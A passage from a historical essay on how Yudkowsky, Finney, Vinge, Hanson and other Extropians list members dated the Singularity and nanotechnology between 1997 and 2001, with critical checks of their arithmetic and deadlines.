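Yudkowsky probably put 2021 into the essay between September 1998 and May 2001. In a March 2000 letter, which he reposted to the list the following year, he described 2035 as the most famous result of matching Moore's law to the brain's processing power and called it "now obsolete, on both counts". He credited it to unnamed "others", although it was the year in his own essay. No complete text from 1996 is known, so an earlier copy with 2021 in it may turn up.

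The derivation of 2021 is missing too. The later text lists the three inputs but not their values. The simplest guess is that they were the letter's values, which give exactly 2021. Repeating the letter's calculation in 2001 would also have given 2021, because five years had passed and the fastest computers were about ten times faster. But a two-year doubling time and a thousandfold gap in 2001 also give 2021, so the match doesn't show which values were used.

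Yudkowsky probably never thought 2021 was the most likely year for the Singularity. He named 2008 on the list in 1997, before the essay is known to have included 2021, and later named 2010. In the version Papworth copied, the sentence right after the date reads, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

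## The argument over dates on the Extropians list, 1997 and 1998

In October 1997 the Extropians argued for several days about Broderick's new book, *The Spike*. He placed the Singularity in the middle of the twenty-first century, but some of the list members he quoted in the book expected it much sooner.

Mitchell Porter, an Australian member, started the thread. In *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Porter (1997) described studying Drexler's *Nanosystems* on his way to Dallas, where he visited Zyvex, a company trying to build an assembler. He could imagine an assembler by 2005 or even 2000. People could then build molecular-scale mechanical computers as powerful as those that Moore's law would otherwise bring in the late 2010s. He thought this would invalidate the usual Moore's law dates for the Singularity, which he gave as 2035 or 2025. He expected the assembler to throw the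 world into chaos for weeks or months, until the first fast minds of about human level took action. But an assembler supplies only hardware, and Porter admitted he was on "much shakier ground" in speculating about the minds.

### Yudkowsky's calculation of 2008

Clemmensen, who expected the Singularity by 2006, wrote that he hadn't realised Yudkowsky was also in the "any day now" camp. Yudkowsky replied on 5 October that he was, but "more in the sense of potential than probability". He thought the most probable year was 2008, which he had worked out by his "oddest calculating method yet".

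According to Yudkowsky, the forecast date of the Singularity was 2035 in 1980 and 2020 in 1995. It had moved one year earlier for every year that passed. If that continued, the forecast made in year t would be

F(t) = 2035 − (t − 1980)

and the Singularity would occur when the forecast year and the current year were the same. Setting F(t) = t gives t = (2035 + 1980) ÷ 2 = 2007.5, or roughly 2008. Put another way, the expected wait had fallen from 55 years to 25 in only fifteen years. It was shrinking by two years every year, so the remaining 25 years would take twelve and a half.

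Yudkowsky found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". A weakness is that it extrapolates people's opinions about technology instead of the technology itself. Someone who knows in 1997 that his forecast in 2005 will be 2010 should already forecast 2010. If forecasters use what they know, their next revision is as likely to move the date later as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction could show that they were consistently too cautious, but Yudkowsky had only two figures, and he didn't say who had made the second.

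He gave other estimates in the same message. He believed the web was already powerful enough to "wake up" if anyone knew how to program it. He wrote that, for all anybody knew at the time, the Singularity could have happened when the AI researcher Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. He also wrote that the Singularity would occur by 2025. He expected several years to pass before "Big Money" went into developing it, and gave 2:1 odds of the Singularity or "worlddeath" within two years of that investment. Those odds amount to a two-thirds probability, which he didn't divide between the best outcome and the worst. They also depend on the investment happening, so for 2008 to fit, it would have had to start by about 2006.

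### Finney's reply

Finney answered the same day that, as far as he could tell, the Singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future". He asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted it for 2035, and doubted that anyone had known about the idea then. He added that AI had been 20 to 30 years away since the 1950s. He suspected that people can guess what technology will do over ten years but have no real idea beyond twenty, so they put their "wonders" safely in the period just after that.

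According to Finney, the forecast moves one year later for every year that passes. A forecast of 2020 made in 1995 fits both his account and Yudkowsky's, because it is 25 years ahead, so the argument depends on what people had predicted earlier. If Finney was right, people in 1980 should have been predicting something like 2000 to 2010.

Yudkowsky had lent out his books and was working from memory. He thought the 2035 figure came from Moravec's first calculation for human-equivalent AI, in "1980 or thereabouts", though possibly in 1984. He also asked how "safe" 2008 was, since it was only eleven years away. This was a fair answer to Finney's point about people putting wonders at a comfortable distance. That habit may explain why so many people favoured the 2020s, but it can't explain a date as close as 2008.

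Finney then cited forecasts with known sources. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec gave dates of 2010 and 2030, which were 22 and 42 years ahead. Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" put the enhancement of intelligence in 1984, 18 years ahead. These intervals vary too much to confirm Finney's range of 20 to 30 years, and the forecasts are for different developments. But none of them supports a date of 2035 for a forecast made in 1980.

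The calculation gives very different results with other forecasts that were available to Yudkowsky:

| Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Year they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 2035, made in 1980 (Yudkowsky's version) | 2020, made in 1995 | 2007.5 |
| 2035, made in 1984 | 2020, made in 1995 | between 2005 and 2006 |
| 2030, made in 1988 (Moravec, personal computer) | 2020, made in 1995 | about 2005 |
| 2010, made in 1988 (Moravec, supercomputer) | 2020, made in 1995 | never |
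| 2035, made in 1980 | 2025, made in 1996 (Yudkowsky's letter) | about 2014 |

If Moravec's supercomputer is the starting point, the forecast moved ten years later in seven years, so the predicted date receded faster than time passed. Yudkowsky's own essay weakens his case further, because it still gave 2035 in 1998. On those figures, the forecast had not moved since 1980.

A fairer test would follow one forecaster over many years. Moravec is the obvious candidate because Yudkowsky had him in mind. Moravec's dates had been moving later since 1978, though partly because of a lack of money.

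### Stine's curves

Finney had compared the Singularity with the film *2001*, whose first audiences found a moon base and a crewed flight to Jupiter plausible within about thirty years. Yudkowsky dismissed those hopes as "wild optimism" not based on earlier rates of progress. Finney replied that extrapolation would have given much the same answer, because a curve of the greatest speed or height that people had reached, continued from about 1970, would have put them at Jupiter by 2000.

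He remembered a message from the previous December, *PREDICTION*, in which Sullivan (1996) recommended the writer G. Harry Stine's May 1961 article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" to everyone who liked to put dates on their predictions. Stine plotted the speed of vehicles against time and got a curve steeper than an exponential, from which he concluded that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982". By his other curves, one person would by 1981 control as much energy as the Sun produces, and anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He thought a computer might have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970.

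Gregory Sullivan didn't want to make fun of Stine, who had seen early that computing power would grow exponentially. He thought the article contained many of the main ideas behind the Singularity, and that Stine might even be broadly more right than wrong. Broderick had similarly told the list in 1996 that parts of a plausible future might resemble Stine's projections, with perhaps "an extra 50 or 100 years lead time". A delay that long would make any forecast of the year badly wrong, though it hardly affects the claim that technology will transform human life.

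A week after Finney brought up Stine, Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, posted the passage about Stine from *The Spike*. It describes Stine's trends as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". A curve through the speeds of several kinds of vehicle, for example, is little help in predicting how much faster any one kind can go. Yudkowsky's calculation has the same fault. He drew a line through two forecasts, possibly by different people using different methods, and treated it as the path of a single quantity that would keep changing at the same rate.

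### Whether computers would stop improving

Finney expected computer technology to hit "a big wall" within ten years. Manufacturers made chips faster by making their parts smaller, but the voltage could not fall below a minimum that depends on the chemistry of silicon. Once the voltage reached that minimum, shrinking the parts further would strengthen the electric field and eventually cause problems. He expected computers to follow an S-curve, as sewing machines had, with growth that looks exponential until it nears a limit.

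Yudkowsky answered "Yawn" and listed possible ways around the limit, from copper circuits to nanotechnology. Finney replied that some of them had nothing to do with the limits of silicon and that most of the others would not be on sale within a decade. For performance at a given price to keep doubling every two years, it would have to double five times in the next ten years, a 32-fold improvement, and Finney wrote, "I don't think it will happen."

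He was right that clock speeds would reach a limit, but wrong about the price of computing. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, in a copy last edited in 2011, reports that a typical chip ran at 300 megahertz in 1998 and that speeds later levelled off at about 5 gigahertz, roughly a 17-fold rise, or four doublings. But manufacturers got around the limit by running several processors at once, so performance per dollar kept improving. According to the FAQ, it had doubled about every two years since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Part of that answer was written in 1998, so it is weak evidence about the following decade. The Virginia Tech supercomputer of 2004 is better evidence, because it arrived earlier and cost less than *Mind Children* had forecast by assuming the same rate of improvement.

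In the same thread, Michael Lorrey had described this way around the wall. He expected affordable computers with many processors to keep progress going for perhaps another decade before they hit a wall too. Brian Atkins, a programmer who was fairly new to the list, also expected hardware to improve for at least twenty years. He was more worried about software, which he thought would progress ever more slowly unless people found a simpler way to develop it. He asked whether "super-hardware" could bring about a Singularity without AI software, or at least make the software possible to write. Hardware kept improving past 2008 and no Singularity followed, so Atkins had identified a more serious obstacle than Finney's wall.

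### The discussion of Vinge's essay

In 1998 Robin Hanson tried to make these arguments more systematic. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people discussing the Singularity covered so many topics that they rarely examined any for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Good, Moravec, Minsky and Drexler were among those who did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could then join an open debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

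Vinge had claimed that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that the world would change beyond recognition very soon afterwards. Hanson and Max More mainly disputed the second claim. In his opening message, Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might produce superhuman AI and an unimaginable world within a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that the AI would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few years more.

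Vinge argued for the speed by analogy. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can try out ideas in their heads, which is thousands of times faster, and computers would run such simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much increase in growth.

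Finney, who had been so sceptical about 2008, now defended Vinge. He suggested that computers might have had little effect because they still did only a tiny part of the world's thinking. If they learned to solve problems as people do, and their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains, the world's problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even this might only mean a doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's answer explains why growth in the twentieth century is a poor test, but it depends on computers learning to think as people do, and neither he nor Hanson estimated when that would happen.

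In his written comment, Hanson returned to his idea that getting smarter might become harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each extra year of education eventually adds less. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for a century, but at a steady rate.

More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He argued that the world already had billions of human-level minds, and they had not yet built anything smarter than themselves. A faster mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity noticeably improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

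More's argument is convincing for one or a few fast minds, but less so if people can copy the first such mind a million times. More granted that millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". Neither he nor Hanson gave a reason why the first superhuman machine could not arrive by 2030. Hanson thought a wider variety of minds would probably begin to appear within a century, and More allowed that a leap past human intelligence might come in the next few decades. They could have accepted Vinge's whole range of years and still expected the world to change much more slowly than Vinge did.

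Vinge still thought the transition would be "superfast", though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He was less certain that it would happen at all. He imagined writing an essay in 2050 to explain why human-level AI had obviously been impossible all along. The explanation would be "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to the software's effectiveness, so even decades of exponential growth in computing would produce slow, steady gains. Large software projects would keep failing as designers tried to do better. Vinge didn't claim this was true, and he admitted he couldn't measure the effectiveness of software.

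He did say how to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept specifying exactly what their systems should do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought the Singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems the way they describe animals. The neural networks behind modern AI fit the second case fairly well, because engineers train them instead of writing them out rule by rule. His test was more useful than anything Clemmensen or Yudkowsky had proposed, because people could apply it long before 2030.

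During the open debate, Vinge ranked the possibilities in the order he would bet on them, though he called betting "really foolish". He put a very fast takeoff first, arising from many small computers working together. Second was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. The enhancement of human intelligence and a gentle merging of people and machines into one larger system tied for third. He gave no probabilities, so he could have thought the second outcome had a chance of nearly one half or a much smaller one. But in 1993 he had written that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030. He may have become less confident since then, or he may have meant less by "surprised" than many of his readers assumed.

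Hanson gave up on 16 September with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had chosen Vinge's version of the Singularity because he thought it specific enough to criticise. He now concluded that Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had described signs to watch for and a way he could be wrong. But he had added no argument for his dates of 2005 to 2030, and no one in the discussion had made him defend them.

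Few of the other commenters gave dates. Broderick reported that several scientists expected the Singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and he ruled out the next decade. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, assumed for the sake of argument that people would build machines smarter than themselves in the next few decades, but thought it "highly questionable" that the machines would dominate human life. Damien Sullivan suggested that in one sense the Singularity had already happened, because companies and markets could make things no single person understands.

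Alexander Chislenko no longer expected a single moment of transition. He had seen futurists plot population, then energy use, then space travel, losing interest in each curve when it slowed, and now they were plotting computer memory and speed. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, but he thought computing was objectively different because it had a plausible connection with creating superhuman intelligence.

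Yudkowsky had a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". In his comment he explained that 2005 was the year by which he wanted the Singularity to happen, not a prediction. His guess was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030, though he wouldn't be surprised if it came the next day. He did not mention 2008. Either the T-shirt or the message of October 1997, read alone, would have given a much narrower idea of what he believed.

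### Sandberg and millenarianism

Several people in the discussion noticed that the Singularity resembled religion. Max More thought that part of its appeal came from its mixture of technology and Christian hopes for the end of the world. Broderick thought it a pity that the timing fell so close to the dates "proposed by the superstitious". Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject because he hoped technology would satisfy some inner need. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and took this as a reason for caution. He noted that successful ideologies have often presented their goals as both good and inevitable, though sometimes the claim is true.

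In December another member, Andrew Ducker, asked the list for a straw poll on what the Singularity was, what would cause it and why it was a good thing. den Otter (1998) defined it as the birth of superintelligence, which he considered unavoidable and quite likely to kill most people. Anders Sandberg replied that everybody seemed to have their own definition and that many of the current ones sounded like millenarianism, the belief that a sudden event will soon replace the existing world with a perfect one. He preferred to see the Singularity as a process in which technology, knowledge and human development strengthen one another, "rather than some mythical rapture".

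A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a forecast is false, and Sandberg did not examine any particular date. But if the Singularity is a gradual process that has already begun, as he defined it, then it has no year of arrival, and someone who names 2008 has to say which event will happen then. One such event would be the first machine smarter than any person, which could come in a particular year even if everything around it changed gradually.

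### How much the dates varied

Clemmensen and Yudkowsky stand out in the archives because they named early years and wrote about them often. They knew they were unusual. In October 1997 Yudkowsky joked that he made everyone else look sane by comparison, so that Vinge could now present himself as a moderate. The views of other people on the list, or commenting in its discussions, differed widely:

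| Person or document | Date | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen | 2006 | the latest year it could happen |
| Yudkowsky | 2005 | a target |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | the most probable year |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | a range without a probability |
| Extropianism FAQ | about 2035 | the most common guess |
| Broderick | around 2050, perhaps 2020 | the opinion of a number of scientists |
| Finney | always 20 to 30 years ahead | a pattern in other people's forecasts |
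| More | none | a surge instead of a Singularity |

The FAQ's date of about 2035 is the nearest thing to a consensus. The FAQ compares a brain that can process 10¹⁷ bits per second with the hundred personal computers that a company could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring one engineer. Together those computers were about 50,000 times too slow. If the computing power available for the same money doubled every two years, it would match the brain's in about 32 years. That would be 2030, so the calculation doesn't quite support the FAQ's date. The FAQ doesn't say how anyone established which guess was the most common, and no count of the members' dates is known.

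People who called themselves Singularitarians gave a narrower range of dates for the Singularity, all between the time of writing and about 2030, according to the undated *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*. Those who thought it could happen immediately believed the necessary hardware already existed. The narrower range is weak evidence of when the Singularity would come, because people who expected it soon had more reason to become Singularitarians.

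Some members refused to name a year. In October 2000 one of them wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident estimates, and that it was "rather foolish" to insist the Singularity would happen before a given time. The member wrote that it might come by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded.

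## Dates set as deadlines: the race with nanotechnology, 1999 and 2000

In June 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, answered a request for unusual ideas about future technology. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he would be "really astonished" if "Life As We Know It" were still around by 2050. He gave a 95% probability that it would end between 2005 and 2040, and a two-thirds probability that it would end between 2010 and 2025.

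The range covers more than the Singularity, because he described two ways ordinary human life might end. In one, the engineers at Zyvex, the company Porter had visited, realise that their assembler has enormous military uses. They are about two months ahead of the US government and six months ahead of every other government. A world war follows, and the planet's crust probably turns into self-copying machines. In the other, volunteers write an AI that learns to redesign itself at about four in the morning and solves nanotechnology in less than a day. *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had given the same outer years that January, saying that it should all be over "one way or the other" by 2025, or 2005 at the earliest and 2040 at the latest.

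He didn't say how likely each ending was, but in March 1999 he had given humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving until a Singularity. If the odds on timing were the same for both endings, the chance of a Singularity between 2010 and 2025 was at most two-thirds of 30%, or 20%. Neither ending came in those years, but the wider range runs until 2040.

### The target of 2010

Four days after giving this range, Yudkowsky told the list he had started writing "The Path to Singularity". He remarked that a futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals. On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced in *SITE* that the plan was finished and wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

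*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave 2010 as a deadline, though anyone who read only the announcement could have taken it for a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". He wanted to build a seed AI, a program that starts below human-level intelligence and improves its own design until it is far above that level. He said the project should aim to finish by 2010, "with 2005 being preferable". He added that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived.

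Yudkowsky's method for making such choices explains why he would aim for an unlikely year. In principle, for each action, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability given that action, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. A project that will probably miss its date can still be worth starting if it makes the worst future less likely. Yudkowsky admitted he had never done the arithmetic. He thought it enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten.

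### The CRNS dates

To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and nobody intervened. He called this the technology's CRNS date, for "Current Rate No Singularity". For each date, he also assumed that none of the other technologies had arrived to help. For the AI date, for instance, he assumed there would be no computers built with nanotechnology.

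| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People with brains altered in childhood start contributing | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

He gave probabilities only for the nanotechnology date. He put the chance of its arrival at 95% between 2002 and 2020, 65% between 2007 and 2015, and 50% by 2012. He then wrote that the 50% point "may be 2010, or earlier", because of recent breakthroughs and large new investments. He called the numbers in the table his "best guesses" and put off explaining where they came from.

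At these rates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. Yudkowsky expected a war to follow that would probably kill most people and might kill everyone, unless a superintelligence that could prevent it already existed. One of the routes to superintelligence therefore had to be completed before nanotechnology arrived. Uploading would have taken forty years from 2000, so it had to progress four times as fast to arrive by 2010. He called this "basically impossible", partly because he thought uploading was hard to accelerate. AI would have taken twenty years, so it had to progress twice as fast. He considered AI easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so he chose it, with a target of 2005 to 2010. Finishing in 2005 would have required a fourfold speed-up, the same speed-up he had ruled out for uploading.

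His curve for nanotechnology shows why he still preferred 2005. Once the 50% point had moved to 2010, an AI project that finished on time in 2010 had an even chance of being too late. If the whole curve moved two years earlier along with its midpoint, and the probability outside the 65% range was split equally between the two sides, nanotechnology had about a one in six chance of arriving before 2005. An AI project that finished in 2005 would then have had about a five in six chance of being first, while an AI that arrived in 2020 would almost certainly have been too late.

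He confused matters slightly by calling the target "2005-2010 CRNS". His definition of a CRNS date assumes that nobody intervenes, but the whole purpose of the target was to intervene.

### Whether nanotechnology meant war

In January 1999 Yudkowsky argued that deterrence would fail with nanotechnology, even though the great powers had gone more than fifty years without a nuclear war. He thought nanotechnology would be far more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less visible preparation, and that striking first would be easier and more rewarding. A nuclear power that felt threatened by a rival's progress might also attack before the rival finished. Some people at the Foresight Institute, which promoted Drexler's ideas, hoped to defend the world with nanomachines called active shields. Yudkowsky thought these might stop a malfunctioning assembler but would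 always lose to military machines.

Billy Brown, another list member, replied that a nuclear war would only set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, and that a Singularity would still follow. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would have a better chance the second time. He guessed that the means to build nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet.

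These arguments concerned weapons that nobody had built. A year later, in the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that he found it difficult to picture "the specific descent into chaos". He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of how long people would need to write the software for each. This is a serious gap in an argument for a deadline, because if the first assemblers are slow and need years of further work, other countries have time to catch up, negotiate or build defences, and the danger comes well after the invention. Hanson later made a similar objection in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He accepted that Drexler had argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology was possible, but found no argument for expecting it to arrive suddenly, beyond the fact that a finished version could do many things quickly.

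In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020, and the earliest was 2006. For nanotechnological war, which he called "nanowar", the most realistic date was before 2015 and the earliest was 2003. War therefore came first on both estimates, although an early AI could still arrive before a late war. Den Otter quoted these dates in his reply and answered that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated superhuman minds, describing the contest as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He proposed escaping to Mars, and was willing to sacrifice almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself.

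Yudkowsky thought the Mars colony had effectively no chance. He argued that delay greatly increased the probability of a "killing war", so the best course was to create a superhuman AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. In a passage that Brown quoted the next day, he called whether such minds would treat humanity well "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but thought all other happy outcomes combined were about ten times less likely.

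This reasoning depends on a high risk of war. Suppose that another ten years of work would raise the chance of a friendly AI from 50% to 80%. If the chance of a fatal war in those ten years is 70%, waiting gives humanity a 24% chance of a good outcome, compared with 50% for rushing. If the chance of war is 10%, waiting gives 72%. The two choices are equal when the risk of war is 37.5%. Yudkowsky's case for hurrying could therefore fail even if nanotechnology was dangerous, provided it was less dangerous than he thought or further away.

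Brown did think it was less dangerous. He thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving powerful new technologies without an early AI, because he expected superhuman minds to emerge gradually and no single one to become invincible. He still wanted progress to be as fast as possible, so that fewer people would die before science could keep them alive indefinitely. He therefore had a reason to hurry but no deadline, since finishing in 2011 would be only slightly worse than finishing in 2010.

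Another member, Lyle Burkhead, told Yudkowsky and den Otter that they were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. He quoted Sandberg's complaint that people on the list seldom checked their ideas about superintelligence against how technology develops, usually without sudden jumps and with several groups close behind the leader. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth's destruction, "So why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" He was right that nothing guarantees human survival, but that is no reason to choose 70% over 10%, and his advice about the Singularity depended on that choice.

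People outside the list had similar fears. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering threatened humanity. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research, including work on superhuman machines, which was the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

### The evidence for nanotechnology by 2010

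Yudkowsky started from Drexler's prediction, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. He combined this with other experts' guesses and adjusted the result for what had happened since. In another essay, which he was still updating in 1999, he wrote that Drexler's rough figure was now 2013 and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes this passage as an example of overconfidence.

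The essay also gives some of his evidence. Scientists could make any DNA sequence and turn it into the corresponding protein. IBM had spelled out its name in xenon atoms. Researchers could use very fine probes to position single atoms and, as of recently, to form chemical bonds. The field was also attracting money. MIT Technology Review described a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science at Rice University, directed by the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, and the US government started a National Nanotechnology Initiative that would spend billions.

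Most of this progress was not towards an assembler. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later examined the subject, pointed out that "nanotechnology" covers carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes. None of these can manufacture large objects to order from atomically precise parts, which was the ability Yudkowsky feared. A government could spend a billion dollars on new materials without bringing that ability closer.

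Yudkowsky also wrote that, with a time machine, 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that "would give us nanotechnology overnight". If so, people in 1999 already had the equipment and lacked only the design. But the size of a design is a poor guide to how long it takes to find, and even a short computer program can take decades to discover.

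In the same essay, Yudkowsky mentions a calculation that gave a much later date. Someone had plotted the smallest size at which people could manipulate matter, and the curve reached single atoms in about 2035. Yudkowsky set it aside because scientists had since moved individual atoms. That was a good reason to reject the curve, but moving a few atoms under a microscope had not produced an assembler, so it gave no new date for one.

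Smalley soon became the best-known critic of assemblers. In September 2001 he objected in *Scientific American* that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat, since they would be made of atoms and could not all fit around the reaction site. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often stay attached to the finger moving it. He and Drexler debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News*, where Baum (2003) introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, but expected molecular assembly to do useful work by the 2020s. So even someone who rejected Smalley's objections could expect nanotechnology a decade or more after Yudkowsky's deadline.

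Nanotechnology of this kind had not arrived by 2010, or by Drexler's date of 2015. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), it was still a proposed technology, by then called atomically precise manufacturing. In June of that year, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reported that academics paid it little explicit attention and did not agree on whether it was feasible. Only a few small non-profit organisations had concentrated on it, though related research on DNA and scanning probes was active. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on nanotechnology, told the Foresight Institute's readers that the original vision of atomically precise productive machinery "fell out of favor". Hall compared this with AI researchers' earlier turn from machines that could learn skills to building the skills directly.

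By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler. Yudkowsky's 95% range had ended in 2020, and his curve implied only about one chance in forty of any later date. This is a worse error than getting the most probable year wrong, because the range was explicitly meant to allow for uncertainty and was far too narrow.

### The figure of more than 70%

Some later accounts say that in 1999 Yudkowsky gave a probability of over 70% for a nanotechnological disaster, or for nanotechnology itself, between 2003 and 2015. The website Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed predictions, prints this as a direct quotation about the development of nanotechnology and cites Garfinkel's essay as its source. The quotation doesn't appear in the passages on nanotechnology that Garfinkel quoted, or in any known text by Yudkowsky.

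The satirical forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes Yudkowsky's March 1999 message to den Otter at length and summarises it as a forecast of catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, with a probability of extinction above 70%. These numbers probably come from the message itself. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", which leaves at least a 70% chance of failure. The years 2003 and 2015 come from his dates for a nanowar.

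He never said that the 70% had to fall between those two years, as combining the figures this way implies. It covered every way humanity might destroy itself before a Singularity, including nuclear war. The version on the website also changes the meaning from the destruction of humanity to the invention of a technology. By coincidence, it is fairly close to what he believed about the invention. His CRNS curve gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and including the years from 2003 raises this to almost 80% if the remaining probability was split equally between the years before 2007 and those after 2015.

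### A deadline that depended on another forecast

Yudkowsky based his target date for AI on when he expected nanotechnology to arrive, so any error in the nanotechnology date carried over to the AI target. If he had used 2015, Drexler's earlier date, the target would have moved about five years later. If he had expected nanotechnology in 2035, AI at its current rate would have arrived fifteen years before it, and there would have been no deadline. Neither change depends on a discovery about AI. The only number in the argument that concerns the speed of AI research is the CRNS date of 2020, and he did not explain how he derived it.

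Setting a deadline also did not mean that anyone could meet it. Yudkowsky believed that AI had to develop as quickly as the World Wide Web had, and that this would take an entire industry. At the time he knew of at least three possible part-time volunteers. He estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, and that the project should have $300,000 available to be sure of surviving for three years. He thought two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and that even a couple of dozen employees might not manage it by 2005 or 2010. He thought the smaller organisation could probably succeed if it had unlimited time.

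He acknowledged that AI and nanotechnology might equally well both develop at "a more relaxed rate", and that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. In a chapter on what to do if nanotechnology came first, he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked closer to 2005, and that meeting it was "not impossible" but "damned tenuous". He thought his existing ideas were sufficient to design the AI, but expected to look back on them in five years and laugh.

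The same chapter has a fallback plan in which the arrival of nanotechnology would be the starting point for the Singularity instead of the deadline. Yudkowsky proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, for computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through vastly more possibilities, and the Singularity would follow as soon as someone could build the computers. In January 1999 he had feared that such a program would need months of debugging, during which somebody would destroy the Earth. Designing it beforehand was meant to remove most of that delay, but nobody could test it on the hardware it needed. He also suggested planning space stations where some people might survive.

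One part of his argument doesn't depend on the failed dates, the preference for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. Bostrom defended this order in 2002, in a passage that *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* also quotes. He argued that a superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful nanomachines and adequate defences against them, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom's argument doesn't require either technology to be close, so it implies no date for either.

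Yudkowsky soon decided that much of the Plan was obsolete. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team build one with fewer resources. By October the Institute's website gave "around 2008 or 2010" as the probable time of its success, so its founders now expected to succeed by 2010.

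## How the expected year moved to 2008, 2000 to 2002

In January 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. Jim Fehlinger, a programmer who had discovered Yudkowsky's web pages in 1997, was delighted. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001) recalled that the date had first been 2035, when he would be 83, and then 2025. The new date would come before he retired or paid off his mortgage.

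Yudkowsky had already named 2008 in October 1997, when he extrapolated from other people's forecasts, and then gone back to 2025. In October 1998 he wrote that several trend lines crossed at about 2025, which made it "the most arguable point", though a single breakthrough might bring the Singularity by 2005. So he chose 2025 partly because he found it easiest to defend, while in 2001 he presented 2008 as the date he expected.

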